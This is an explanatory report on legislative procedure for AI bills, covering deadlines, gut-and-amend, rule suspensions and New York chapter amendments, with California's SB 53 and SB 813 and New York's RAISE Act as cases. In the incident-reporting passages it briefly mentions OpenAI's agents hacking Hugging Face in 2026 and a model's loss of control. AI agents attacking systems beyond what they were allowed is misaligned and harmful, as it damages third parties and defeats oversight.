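### Deadlines for new bills

A legislator with a late idea usually needs an existing bill as a vehicle because of the deadlines. California's constitution bars committees and both houses from acting on a bill "until the 31st day after the bill is introduced", as quoted in the California Legislature's *Senate Constitutional Amendment No. 3* (2015). The budget bill is exempt, and three-fourths of a house can waive the wait for any other bill. Late in the session, a bill introduced in February has already met this requirement, whatever its text was during the wait.

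Members of the Arizona House may introduce bills during the first 29 days of a regular session, and after that only with permission from the Rules Committee. House committees must finish considering House bills in the week of the sixtieth day, unless the Speaker gives written permission to continue.

Colorado also limits each member to five bills per session unless the chamber's Committee on Delayed Bills permits more, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Joint Rule 24* (2024). A majority that wants a late bill can therefore introduce one. In 2023, Democrats introduced a major property-tax bill with eight days left in the session and a companion bill on tax refunds five days later, according to TSS Colorado's *New Colorado House rule could limit debate on controversial bills*. The original-purpose clause did not slow them down. But a new bill at least has a number, a title and a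 list of sponsors that match its contents.

Another Illinois deadline, 31 May, may explain some of the hurry over SB 315. A bill passed after that date cannot take effect until June of the following year unless three-fifths of each house vote for an earlier date. The House passed SB 315 on 27 May, and some of its duties begin in January 2027. From 1 June, keeping the January date would have required 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate; the bill received 110 and 52. Its sponsors could not be sure of those totals in advance, but they had more time under the constitution than they used.

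### The fewest days in which a bill can pass

Suppose a legislature has the Illinois readings rule and nobody waives it. Committees can meet at any hour, and the second chamber can hold its first reading on the day the bill arrives, as the Illinois House did with SB 315.

A new bill needs at least five days to pass both chambers. The first chamber holds its three readings on days 1, 2 and 3, and passes the bill on day 3. The second chamber holds its first reading that same day and the other two on days 4 and 5.

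A shell bill at third reading in the first chamber has already had two readings there. On day 1, the first chamber replaces the text and passes the bill, and the second chamber gives it a first reading. The second chamber holds its remaining two readings on days 2 and 3, so the new text needs at least three days to pass both chambers.

A legislature can pass entirely new text in one day if the shell bill has already passed the first chamber and reached third reading in the second. The second chamber replaces the text and passes the bill, and the first chamber concurs the same day. The Illinois firearms law of 2023 came close to this, taking around 24 hours from introduction to passage by both chambers, according to Capitol Fax.

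The total waiting times differ because California's constitution requires a new bill to wait until the 31st day after its introduction and a new text to wait 72 hours. Capitol Weekly reports that the two houses disagree over how to apply the 72-hour wait. The figures below apply it to the vote in each house.

| Starting point | Illinois rule | California rules, without waivers |
|---|---|---|
| New bill | 5 days | 35 days |
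| Shell at third reading in the first chamber | 3 days | 6 days |
| Shell at third reading in the second chamber | 1 day | 4 days |

On these figures, the shell saved Illinois only two days of readings. A new bill introduced on 11 May could have passed both chambers by 15 May, twelve days before the House voted on SB 315. So the readings rule can't be the reason for using a shell. Any other time the shell saved came from deadlines and committee steps, which the chambers control.

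In California, a shell in the first chamber saves 29 days, which may be partly why people associate gut and amend with that state. Even without a shell, a new bill could pass in four days if three-fourths of each house waived the month's wait and two-thirds waived the readings, because only the 72-hour delay would remain.

Colorado requires two separate days in each chamber, so a new bill needs at least three days if the second chamber starts on the day the first one finishes. The companion tax bill of 2023 was introduced with about three days left in the session.

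### When a rewritten bill goes back to committee

Few constitutions guarantee that a committee will hear the text that becomes law. The Illinois constitution requires public notice of committee meetings but doesn't oblige a committee to consider any particular bill or amendment, so Amendments 3 and 4 to SB 315 could go straight to the floor.

Colorado's voters adopted a stronger rule in 1988. No bill can become law unless the chamber has referred it to a committee, and the committee has considered it "upon its merits" and returned it. Anything done in breach of this rule is "null and void". However, the clause has no provision for text that members substitute on the floor after the committee has finished, so limiting those substitutions is left to the original-purpose clause.

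The Arizona House has the most practical rule for replace-everything amendments, or strikers, because it allows them but confines them to committees. A member must give notice by 5 p.m. on the second working day before the committee meets. The notice must include a draft for each committee member and be posted on the House website, and a revised agenda must list the title of the new text. The House forbids strikers in its Rules Committee and in conference committees, and it accepts them on the floor only if a committee has already proposed them.

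Under this rule, Edly-Allen's Amendment 1 to SB 315, filed on a Monday for a Wednesday hearing, would have been on time if she filed it before five o'clock. Amendment 2 would have been one day late, because she filed it on a Tuesday for a hearing the next day. The rule would not have applied to Amendments 3 and 4, which only deleted sentences.

Arizona's rules also let House co-sponsors of a House bill withdraw their names after a striker. The rules do not ensure that members with relevant expertise see the new text. An AI striker offered in the House Commerce Committee can stay there, even though the House has a Science and Technology Committee. If the Senate replaces the text of a House bill, the Speaker "may" send it to a conference committee made up mainly of members who usually handle the subject, with public testimony, but is not required to.

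Legislators can also take a bill away from a committee. In the Arizona House, this requires a petition from three-fifths of the members. In the Colorado House, any member can demand a bill three days after its referral, and a majority of all members can enforce the demand. Sponsors with a shell bill don't need either procedure, because the shell has usually left committee already.

### Who can waive each rule

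| State | Rule | Where it stands | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Single subject | Constitution | Nobody |
| | No action for 30 days after introduction | Constitution | Three-fourths of the house |
| | Three readings | Constitution | Two-thirds of the house |
| | 72 hours in final form | Constitution | The governor, by an emergency statement, and then two-thirds of the house |
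| Illinois | Single subject; three readings | Constitution | Nobody |
| | Reasonable notice of committee meetings | Constitution | Nobody |
| | Exact notice period for House committees | House rule | The House, which voted 66–29 to do so for SB 315 |
| New York | Three legislative days in final form | Constitution | The governor, by a message of necessity |
| | Committee referral | Chamber rules | The chamber |
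| Arizona | Single subject | Constitution | Nobody |
| | Three readings | Constitution | Two-thirds of the house, in an emergency |
| | Introduction deadline | House rule | The Rules Committee |
| | Germaneness; notice of strikers | House rule | A majority of all members that includes the Speaker |
| Colorado | Original purpose; single subject | Constitution | Nobody |
| | Committee referral; votes on two days | Constitution | Nobody |
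| | Five bills per member | Joint rule | The chamber's Committee on Delayed Bills |
| | 24 hours before concurrence | House rule | The majority leader |

California's rules on sending a rewritten bill back to committee are also chamber rules. The legislature suspended some of its rules for SB 813, the AI bill discussed in the next section.

The entries under chamber rules can make a rule look harder to set aside than it is. Suspending a permanent rule of the Colorado House takes two-thirds of the members, but the House customarily adopts its rules as temporary ones, which a bare majority of 33 can amend. In Arizona, a majority can suspend a rule if it includes the Speaker.

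Some chamber rules also lapse when late replacements are most likely. For the first 110 days of Colorado's 120-day session, the House allows only technical amendments at third reading. After that it allows what the Denver Gazette's *Colorado General Assembly implements rule changes for final days of 2024 session* (2024) calls "substantial amendments". The chamber's *House Rules* (2021) give members 24 hours before they vote on the Senate's changes to a House bill. The wait doesn't apply in the last three days of a session, and on any other day the majority leader can end it without debate by announcing "an impending deadline".

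## Suspending the rules at the end of a session in California

California's 72-hour wait doesn't require a committee to review the final text of a bill, and each house can suspend its own rules on sending a rewritten bill back to committee. Legislators have the most reason to suspend these rules in the last weeks of a session, when they are still negotiating and most committees have finished their work.

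Two AI bills changed a great deal in those weeks: SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, and Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), on the independent evaluation of AI systems, passed in 2026. Neither changed its subject, so anyone following them by topic would have had no warning of the changes. The Assembly held an extra committee hearing on the late text of SB 53 but not on that of SB 813.

### SB 53 grows in the Assembly

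The Senate approved SB 53 37 to 0 when it was a much smaller bill. It proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for AI research, and protections for whistleblowers at companies that train the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024, and then asked a group of experts for a report on frontier models. The experts published it in June 2025. On 8 July, Wiener added most of what is now the law to SB 53.

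The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the result. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol and, with each new model, a transparency report. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. The bill's heading still read "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". The Senate had voted before the bill contained these duties, so its committees had not examined them. Senators would vote on them only at concurrence.

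The privacy committee did examine them and approved the bill 10–0. Besides the thresholds and disclosures described earlier, its amendments added a yearly independent audit of whether a developer had followed its own protocol. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

### The text of 5 September

By 5 September the audits had gone, along with much else.

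| | July text, with the committee's amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Smaller developers of frontier models | No duties | Basic transparency reports and incident reports |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
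| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Developers publish them | Developers send the state confidential summaries |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
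| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Most of these changes favoured developers, and the committee's staff attributed them to opponents' concerns. Two made the bill stricter, by halving the number of casualties needed for a risk to count as catastrophic and by giving some basic duties to companies too small for the main ones.

The changes to incident reporting mattered within a year. The July wording covered a loss of control that damaged property, so OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that it did not have to report the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, though it could still have disputed whether the hack fitted that description. The July text also lacked the condition on deceptive models that Arnold and Llerena later thought the hardest to meet.

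### The extra hearing of 11 September

On Thursday 11 September, six days after the new text appeared, the privacy committee took up the bill again. Its staff wrote a second analysis for the hearing, the 29-page *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The first two pages list how the bill had narrowed since the 10–0 vote, so a member could quickly have learned that it had dropped the audits and now covered some incidents only if they caused harm.

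The staff also warned that "some advocates may not have had time to update their positions". The larger organisations evidently had, since Anthropic's letter of support describes the confidential summaries, which were new, and a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations cites the amendments of 5 September. But the analysis lists more than 50 supporters, including the advocacy group Encode under three names, so the staff had probably carried much of the list over from earlier versions. A legislator couldn't tell from the list how many of those groups still supported the bill without audits.

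The trade associations also wanted the bill to make clear that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. Amendment 4 to SB 315 left the same question open in Illinois the following year, but members of the California committee had the problem in front of them in writing.

The legislature planned to finish on 12 September, and any amendment on the 11th would have restarted the 72-hour wait. Unless the legislature stayed later, the committee could realistically only approve the text or stop it, not correct it. The staff pointed out, for example, that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had lost their whistleblower protection along with the other contractors, but by then members could use this mainly to decide how to vote.

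### SB 813 from occupational therapy to an AI commission

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 to make occupational therapists keep client records for ten years after discharge instead of seven, as the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. On 26 March he replaced that text with a plan for certifying AI models. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate could act on the bill from 24 March, so the mandatory waiting period after introduction ended two days before the AI text appeared.

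Under the new plan, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Anyone sued over injuries or property damage caused by a certified model would have a defence in court, unless they had acted intentionally. The Senate moved the bill from its business and professions committee to its Judiciary Committee, whose staff called the protection "near total immunity". In the staff's example, a company keeps certified self-driving vehicles on the road after noticing serious safety problems, one of the vehicles kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

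The committee weakened the defence to a presumption of due care, which a plaintiff could rebut, and approved the bill 10–0 on 29 April. In May, the Appropriations Committee held it back.

McNerney amended the bill on 5 January 2026 to drop the liability protection and propose a state AI standards commission, which would designate expert evaluators called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), prepared for the floor vote, lists the Judiciary Committee's 10–0 vote beside the amendment date of 5 January, but that committee had voted on the old plan. The Appropriations Committee approved the new one 5–2, and the Senate passed it 31–7 on 27 January, without a policy hearing on the commission.

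The Assembly held the missing hearing on 1 July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission within the state's new Business and Consumer Services Agency that would write two sets of voluntary standards, one for meeting the legal minimum and one for going well beyond it. Ordinary AI auditors could check the first set, while IVOs, "effectively super-auditors", would check the second.

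The committee made several changes in response to outsiders. Encode objected that the governor appointed too many of the commission's members, so the committee gave the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The staff suggested that McNerney could integrate the commission more fully into the agency or have working groups draft the standards. The committee approved the bill 11–2.

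### Three suspensions in August

The official history identifies each suspended rule only by number, but the steps around the suspensions give a fair idea of what they allowed.

On 13 August, the Assembly suspended its Rule 63. The same day, the Appropriations Committee approved SB 813 by 11 votes to 3, and the Assembly gave the bill a second reading, amended it and sent it to the Rules Committee. In July, the Assembly took similar steps without suspending the rule, but it waited until the day after the privacy committee's vote. Rule 63 therefore probably prevents a bill from having its second reading on the same day as a committee vote. The August amendment was small and appears to have removed a clause that made SB 813 depend on the enactment of Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), a bill to register AI auditors.

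The Rules Committee then held SB 813 for eleven days without recording a vote. On 24 August, while the bill was still in the committee, McNerney amended it to remove the commission. The same day, the Assembly suspended Rule 96, which evidently limits how members can withdraw a bill from a committee, and brought the new text straight to the floor. The Rules Committee could instead have sent the bill back to the privacy committee.

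Joint Rule 61(b)(16), part of the two houses' shared deadline calendar, sets the last day for amending bills on the floor in the second year of a session. This reserves the final days for voting. The Assembly suspended the rule on 26 August and amended SB 813 again.

These suspensions exempted the bill from internal deadlines and a few procedural steps, but they did not shorten the 72-hour wait. The final text was public from 26 August, and the Assembly voted on the 30th, a day before the session had to end. The lack of a hearing was a larger omission. The Assembly could evidently arrange one at short notice, since the SB 53 hearing a year earlier had taken place the day before the planned end of the session.

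### What no policy committee heard

The privacy committee and the governor saw quite different bills.

| | Text heard on 1 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | A new seven-member commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| Standards | The commission writes two sets | Working groups help the agency to identify existing ones |
| Job of an IVO | To check whether an AI system goes well beyond the legal minimum | To assess a system's risks and identify the metrics for doing so |
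| Payment from the company under assessment | Not mentioned | Allowed at market rates, if it doesn't depend on the result |
| Yearly report by each IVO | None | To the agency and the legislature |
| Obligation to hire an evaluator | None stated | The text expressly rules it out |
| Dependence on AB 1405 | Takes effect only if AB 1405 does | None |

The amendments of 24 August changed who decides what a safe AI system is. Under the July version of the bill, a public commission would have written the standards and IVOs would have applied them. Under the final law, an organisation that wants to become an IVO proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether to designate it. This may work better in a field where tests go out of date within months, but it also gives private evaluators much more influence, and no policy committee considered whether that was wise.

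The amendments of 26 August changed how the bill treated evaluators' independence. For two days, the bill had defined an IVO as an organisation without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The final text moves independence from the definition to a list of criteria that the agency must consider, and the item on dependence no longer mentions money. There was a practical reason for a change, because the earlier definition, read strictly, might have disqualified any evaluator that earned much of its income from one developer, and few organisations other than developers are likely to pay for such work.

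Who pays the evaluator is one of the main questions in designing any audit system. Senate Judiciary staff had worried about it in 2025. The privacy committee's July analysis quoted a proposal by Anthropic for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer. A hearing in late August could have compared that proposal with the new clause. Instead, Assembly members received a floor analysis of the final text that said IVOs must be "financially independent", which is stronger than anything the text requires.

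The quick rewrite also left two drafting problems. The law defines an "AI auditor" as someone who conducts a "covered audit", but then defines the term "covered AI audit". Another clause makes a company's audit relevant in a lawsuit if it was done under a standard "identified under this chapter". Under the July version, the commission would have published standards that a reader could look up. The final law requires the agency to publish criteria for IVOs, and it is unclear which standards count as identified. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to this before the final vote. A court will probably be able to resolve the mismatched terms, but the uncertainty about standards could affect the outcome of a case.

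### The votes of 30 August

The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the same day. The Senate staff's analysis for that vote is time-stamped 6:27 p.m., so senators had less than six hours to read it before voting.

LegiScan's history lists the Senate's concurrence vote as 37–0, but its roll call shows 39–0 with one of the 40 senators absent. Two members may have added their votes after the clerk announced the result, but nothing in the record confirms this. The bill needed 21 votes, so the difference did not affect the outcome. On either count, none of the seven senators who had opposed the commission in January voted against the final version.

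Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September together with AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as a state registry for AI auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country and stresses that it is voluntary.

### Both bills on the six checks

| Check | SB 53, text of 5 September 2025 | SB 813, text of 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-expert committee | The Assembly's privacy committee | None |
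| Public notice | Six days before the hearing | Four days before the votes, with no hearing |
| Testimony | A hearing | Letters only |
| Written analysis | A full committee analysis | Floor analyses |
| Fiscal review | Apparently of an earlier text only | Of earlier texts only |
| Time between final text and vote | At least six days | Four days |

SB 53 was reviewed well for a bill that changed so late. The review was weakest in the Senate, where no committee examined the main duties before the bill left, and on fiscal questions. Between July and September, responsibility for receiving incident reports moved from the attorney general to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, so any estimate based on the July text would have covered the wrong office's costs.

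Fiscal review of SB 813 was even less useful to the people voting on it. In early August, the Assembly's Appropriations staff had expected ongoing costs in the tens of millions of dollars, mainly for the commission and its standards. After the commission was dropped from the bill, the Assembly's floor analysts gave the cost as "Unknown". The Senate's analysis of 30 August reprinted three earlier estimates for provisions that were no longer in the bill: the attorney general's designation of certifiers, the presumption of due care (for the extra lawsuits under it), and the commission.

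The record of who supported SB 813 also became outdated as the text changed. Ten organisations had registered their support for the July version. By 30 August, the Senate's staff had verified three supporters (Anthropic, Encode and the bill's non-profit sponsor, Fathom) and one opponent, the Business Software Alliance. Some former supporters may have lost interest when the bill dropped the commission, or may not have heard about the change. The Assembly's analysts quoted Fathom and the Chamber of Commerce but noted that both were writing about "a previous version of the bill", so members had to guess what either organisation thought of the current version.

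### Whether either bill was a gut and amend

SB 53 shouldn't be called a replace-everything bill, because its subject stayed the same. It already concerned powerful AI models when the Senate passed it, and it kept CalCompute and the whistleblower rules when it gained new duties. Late amendments reduced those duties.

SB 813 became a gut and amend in March 2025, when provisions on AI certification replaced its text on occupational therapists' record-keeping. The switch did little harm to committee review. The new text was public for 34 days before the Judiciary Committee heard it, longer than the constitution requires for a new bill, and the committee's staff gave the bill its most thorough analysis.

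The amendments of August 2026 look more like a compromise than a substitution. IVOs had been in the bill since January, and the final law keeps several tests that the privacy committee had approved in July, including technical competence, the management of conflicts of interest, and grounds for removing an evaluator who misrepresents its work. McNerney also followed the committee staff's suggestion to rely more on an existing agency and on working groups, which answered the Chamber's complaint that seven commissioners would have to understand every industry. The result is the kind of retreat legislators often want from hearings. It is smaller than the bill the committee heard, will probably cost less, and doesn't force any company to hire an evaluator.

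That is a good enough reason to reject the label for August, but a weaker defence of skipping a hearing, because some of the late changes did more than shrink the bill. Nobody on the privacy committee had approved letting evaluators propose their own methods while being paid by the companies they assess.

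## Rewriting a law after it has passed in New York

California and Illinois legislators settled the text of their frontier AI laws before the final votes. In New York, bargaining can begin again after both chambers have passed a bill, and the governor can sign it on condition that the legislature passes a second bill amending it the next year. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because every signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of the state's laws. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act under an agreement to replace its entire text.

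### How a chapter amendment works

Both chambers often pass bills in the rush before the session ends in June. Once a bill reaches the governor, she has ten days to act on it, not counting Sundays, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. But the constitution sets no deadline for legislators to send it to her. According to MultiState, they wait by custom until she asks for it, so she can leave a controversial bill until late December.

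Before signing a bill, the governor negotiates privately with the Assembly Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the bill's sponsors. If they agree on changes, she signs the original bill and issues a memo describing the deal. The memo sometimes leaves out specifics, according to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by the open-government group Reinvent Albany. The public sees the revised wording only when a sponsor introduces it as a new bill. Both chambers usually pass that bill between January and March, and the governor signs it.

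The guide gives a made-up example in which the legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but doesn't want to be seen vetoing it, so she signs it in return for a promise to pass a second bill raising the limit to $12,000. The limit is $2,000 until the second bill becomes law.

No law requires the legislature to pass a chapter amendment it has promised, though Reinvent Albany knew of none that had failed. When Democrats took over the state Senate in 2019, they passed six left over from the Republican majority's last year. That was an easy test, because the original bills had met almost no opposition.

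Many chapter amendments only correct mistakes, such as a reference to the wrong section of law. Hochul's predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, began using them for larger policy changes. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice Cuomo's rate.

### What each side can threaten

The governor can threaten a veto, and legislators can rarely counter the threat. Bragg and Mellins found that Democrats had enough seats to override vetoes in three successive sessions but never did so. Richard Gottfried, who spent 52 years in the Assembly, called an override "the nuclear option". The governor also benefits when bills arrive late in the year, since legislators have gone home by December. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group suggested that legislators pass contested bills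 in January or February and send them to the governor immediately. The governor's ten days to act would then run out while members were still in Albany and able to override a veto.

Legislators have some leverage. Vetoing a popular bill brings the governor bad headlines, and she can't change the text without the votes of both chambers. Legislators can also refuse her terms, as they did twice over the Grieving Families Act, but she vetoed the bill both times. Its Senate sponsor, Brad Hoylman-Sigal, still thought a chapter amendment was generally better than a veto, because a sponsor gets part of a law and can return for the rest. Advocates may find it harder to return, since public interest in a cause often fades once the governor has signed something.

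### The RAISE Act goes through the legislature

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores gave the leading AI companies two drafts before he introduced it, and some replied in detail, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The Assembly's Science and Technology Committee sent an amended version to the Codes Committee in May 2025, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

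The history in Open States' *S 6953* shows that the Senate's specialist committee, Internet and Technology, received the bill on 27 March and never voted on it. The text changed on 3 June and 9 June. On 12 June the Senate moved the bill from that committee to the Rules Committee, which approved it 20–0. The full Senate passed it 58–1 that day. The Assembly also passed it that day, but the history omits its vote count. The Rules Committee was meeting that afternoon while the Senate voted on other bills, according to the transcript in New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025), though the committee may have met again later.

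### Hochul's rewrite

The industry groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had lobbied legislators against the bill and failed. By November they were among those pressing Governor Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The bill formally reached her on 9 December, and reports of her counterproposal appeared within days. She had crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text taken almost verbatim from California's SB 53, according to a draft described in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Her proposal amounted to a replace-everything amendment, made after the legislature had passed the bill.

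Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* describes some concessions the sponsors won. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and their safety frameworks would have to be more detailed. A new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee the law and write rules under it. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and the test that used a company's spending on computing to decide whether the law covered it.

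Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. In her memo, she said she had agreed with the legislature on "certain clarifications" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). S 8828, the bill that made these clarifications, repealed the act's entire article of the General Business Law and replaced it with a new one.

### The two versions compared

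The table draws on the text of S 8828 and on *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a model distilled from one | Over 10^26 operations |
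| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 90th day after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The change in coverage matters most for well-funded startups. A developer that has spent $300 million on training frontier models and earns $50 million a year would have had to meet every requirement of the June bill. Under the amended law, it must publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. The amended law is broader in that it has no minimum training cost, so it now covers a wealthy company whose model passes the computing threshold cheaply.

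Part of the release ban survives, but only if a developer chooses to put it in its own framework. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its framework, so a company that has promised not to release a certain kind of model must keep that promise or revise it. If it revises the promise, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The June bill also defined reportable incidents more broadly. It included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had yet been hurt (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). If Hochul had signed the bill without conditions, the duty to report such events would have been in force when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could have argued that the hack was not evidence of harm on that scale, but its case would have been harder to make than under the California wording.

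Cooley also lists yearly audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions the amendment removed, but the legislature may have dropped both itself on 9 June, three days before the vote. Both were in the version of 3 June. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), California's law had whistleblower protection and the passed New York bill did not.

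### Eight days in March

The signed RAISE Act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the 90th day after it became law. Hochul signed S 8828, which moved the start to January 2027, on 27 March. On a literal reading, the original act, with its release ban and $30 million penalties, was in force for the eight days in between.

The gap probably had no practical effect, since everyone involved knew that a replacement was coming. But the signed text misled people who relied on it. Four days after the signing, the lawyers Berman and Oberfield wrote that the law would be enforceable in 90 days, while IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gave the date as 1 January 2027.

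### What the committees did with S 8828

Bores introduced the replacement in the Assembly as A 9449 on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced S 8828 in the Senate two days later. The Senate sent S 8828 only to the Rules Committee, which approved it 19–0 on 20 January, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*. The full Senate passed it 58–1 on 28 January. The Senate had passed the June version by the same margin, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of the release ban.

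The Assembly reviewed the bill more fully. FastDemocracy's *A 9449* shows that the Science and Technology Committee approved it on 21 January and the Codes Committee a week later. The bill then went to Ways and Means, the fiscal committee, and LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A09449* records another approval on 25 February, presumably by that committee. The Assembly substituted the Senate's identical bill for A 9449 and passed it on 11 March.

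On paper, this was a better review than SB 315 got in Illinois. A specialist committee voted on the final text, and the public had about three weeks to read it before the Senate's vote and two months before the Assembly's. Neither bill's history lists a public hearing, but one may have taken place, since such histories mostly record referrals and votes.

The committees had time but very little freedom to change the text. PRIA lists only one version of S 8828, the one Gounardes introduced. Hochul had already kept her side of the bargain by signing the original act, and any substantial amendment would have reopened the bargain. Even an apparent drafting error survived. The New York State Senate's text exempts developers' assessments of risk from internal use from public records requests if they are submitted under section 1421, but the duty to send the state summaries of those assessments is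 in section 1422. Correcting the number would not have disadvantaged anyone, but it would have required a new print of the bill and the agreement of both chambers.

### Messages of necessity and budget bills

A New York governor can also speed up a bill before it passes by waiving the three-day wait with a message of necessity. A majority of the chamber has to accept the message, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. The message can leave members with almost no time to read the text, though it doesn't replace committee review.

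Neither version of the RAISE Act seems to have needed a message of necessity. The June text appeared three days before the votes, S 8828 waited for weeks, and neither bill's history lists a message.

The budget gives the governor more control over policy. The governor submits the budget bills, and the constitution requires the legislature to state its additions separately, each with a single purpose. In a 2026 resolution, the New York State Senate complained that the way Hochul had structured her bills limited its ability to amend them. These bills cover much more than spending. One from 2026 has parts on private student loans and on insurance discounts for drivers with dashboard cameras, according to the New York State Assembly's *Memorandum in Support*.

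A frontier AI law could probably fit in a budget bill, and legislators who disliked it would have to fight over it while trying to finish the budget. Hochul didn't use that route for the RAISE Act, and both versions passed as standalone bills. A budget could still include smaller AI measures, which would be easy to miss among dozens of unrelated parts.

### Whether this was ordinary lawmaking

The constitution supports Hochul's defenders. Voters elected her, she has a veto, and sponsors who want a law must consider what she will sign. A chapter amendment must pass both houses and receive the governor's approval like any other bill, according to *What is a chapter amendment in New York* on the lawyer's blog willstrustsestates.info. Vetoing a bill instead can also be slow. After Newsom vetoed California's stricter AI bill in 2024, the state waited a year for SB 53.

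Hochul defended the result as a "unified benchmark" shared with California, and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed more consistent state rules. These are good reasons to prefer the amended text, but they don't explain why the negotiators had to settle it in private. The wording Hochul later borrowed from SB 53 wasn't in that bill until Senator Wiener added it in July 2025, but Hochul could have raised her objections to New York's bill in the spring, while the committees still had it. She has complained that legislators leave no time for this when they pass 500 bills in about a week. Gottfried, answering on behalf of governors in general, said their staff could spend their lives negotiating bills that never pass.

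The wording New York borrowed from SB 53 had been through committees in California, but the clauses New York added had not had even that review. SB 53 has no equivalent of the ownership statements, the fees that fund the new office or the office's broad power to write rules. The public first saw the wording of these clauses in January, after the deal was done.

Critics object that legislators examined one text and New York got another. That is true in practice, whatever the law's status for eight days in March, but the earlier review was less thorough than the objection implies. The Senate's technology committee never voted on the June bill, and its final wording was three days old when it passed. More seriously, a handful of people reversed a decision that both chambers had made in public. The chambers had voted to forbid the release of dangerously risky models, against the wishes of an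 organised industry lobby, and the reversal came in a negotiation that only some of the affected groups could influence.

The legislature could have honoured the deal and still reviewed the text properly, because only the start date was urgent. A one-sentence bill passed before 19 March could have moved that date to 2027, leaving months for hearings on everything else. Hochul would have had to trust legislators not to use the hearings to back out of the deal.

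The sponsors have since tried to recover some of what they gave up. According to LegiList's *S 10456*, Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have the new office set minimum standards for safety frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The Senate sent it to the Internet and Technology Committee.

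## Attaching provisions to bills that must pass in the US Congress

The US Constitution does not limit a bill to one subject, require three readings or make members wait before they vote on a new text. It lets each chamber write its own rules, and a majority of the House can waive most of its own rules for a particular bill. But in the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually prevent a vote by refusing to end debate. People who want a contested AI rule therefore look for a bill the Senate already intends to pass, or for a procedure that needs only a majority.

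So far, members of Congress have used these routes mainly to try to block state AI laws, and less to try to put duties on developers.

### Substitutes and shell bills

Members of Congress call a replace-everything amendment an "amendment in the nature of a substitute". Committees often use one just to produce a clean redraft. A substitute can affect committee review more when the Senate replaces the text of a House-passed bill with something else, because the House can then accept the new text in a single vote without sending it to a House committee.

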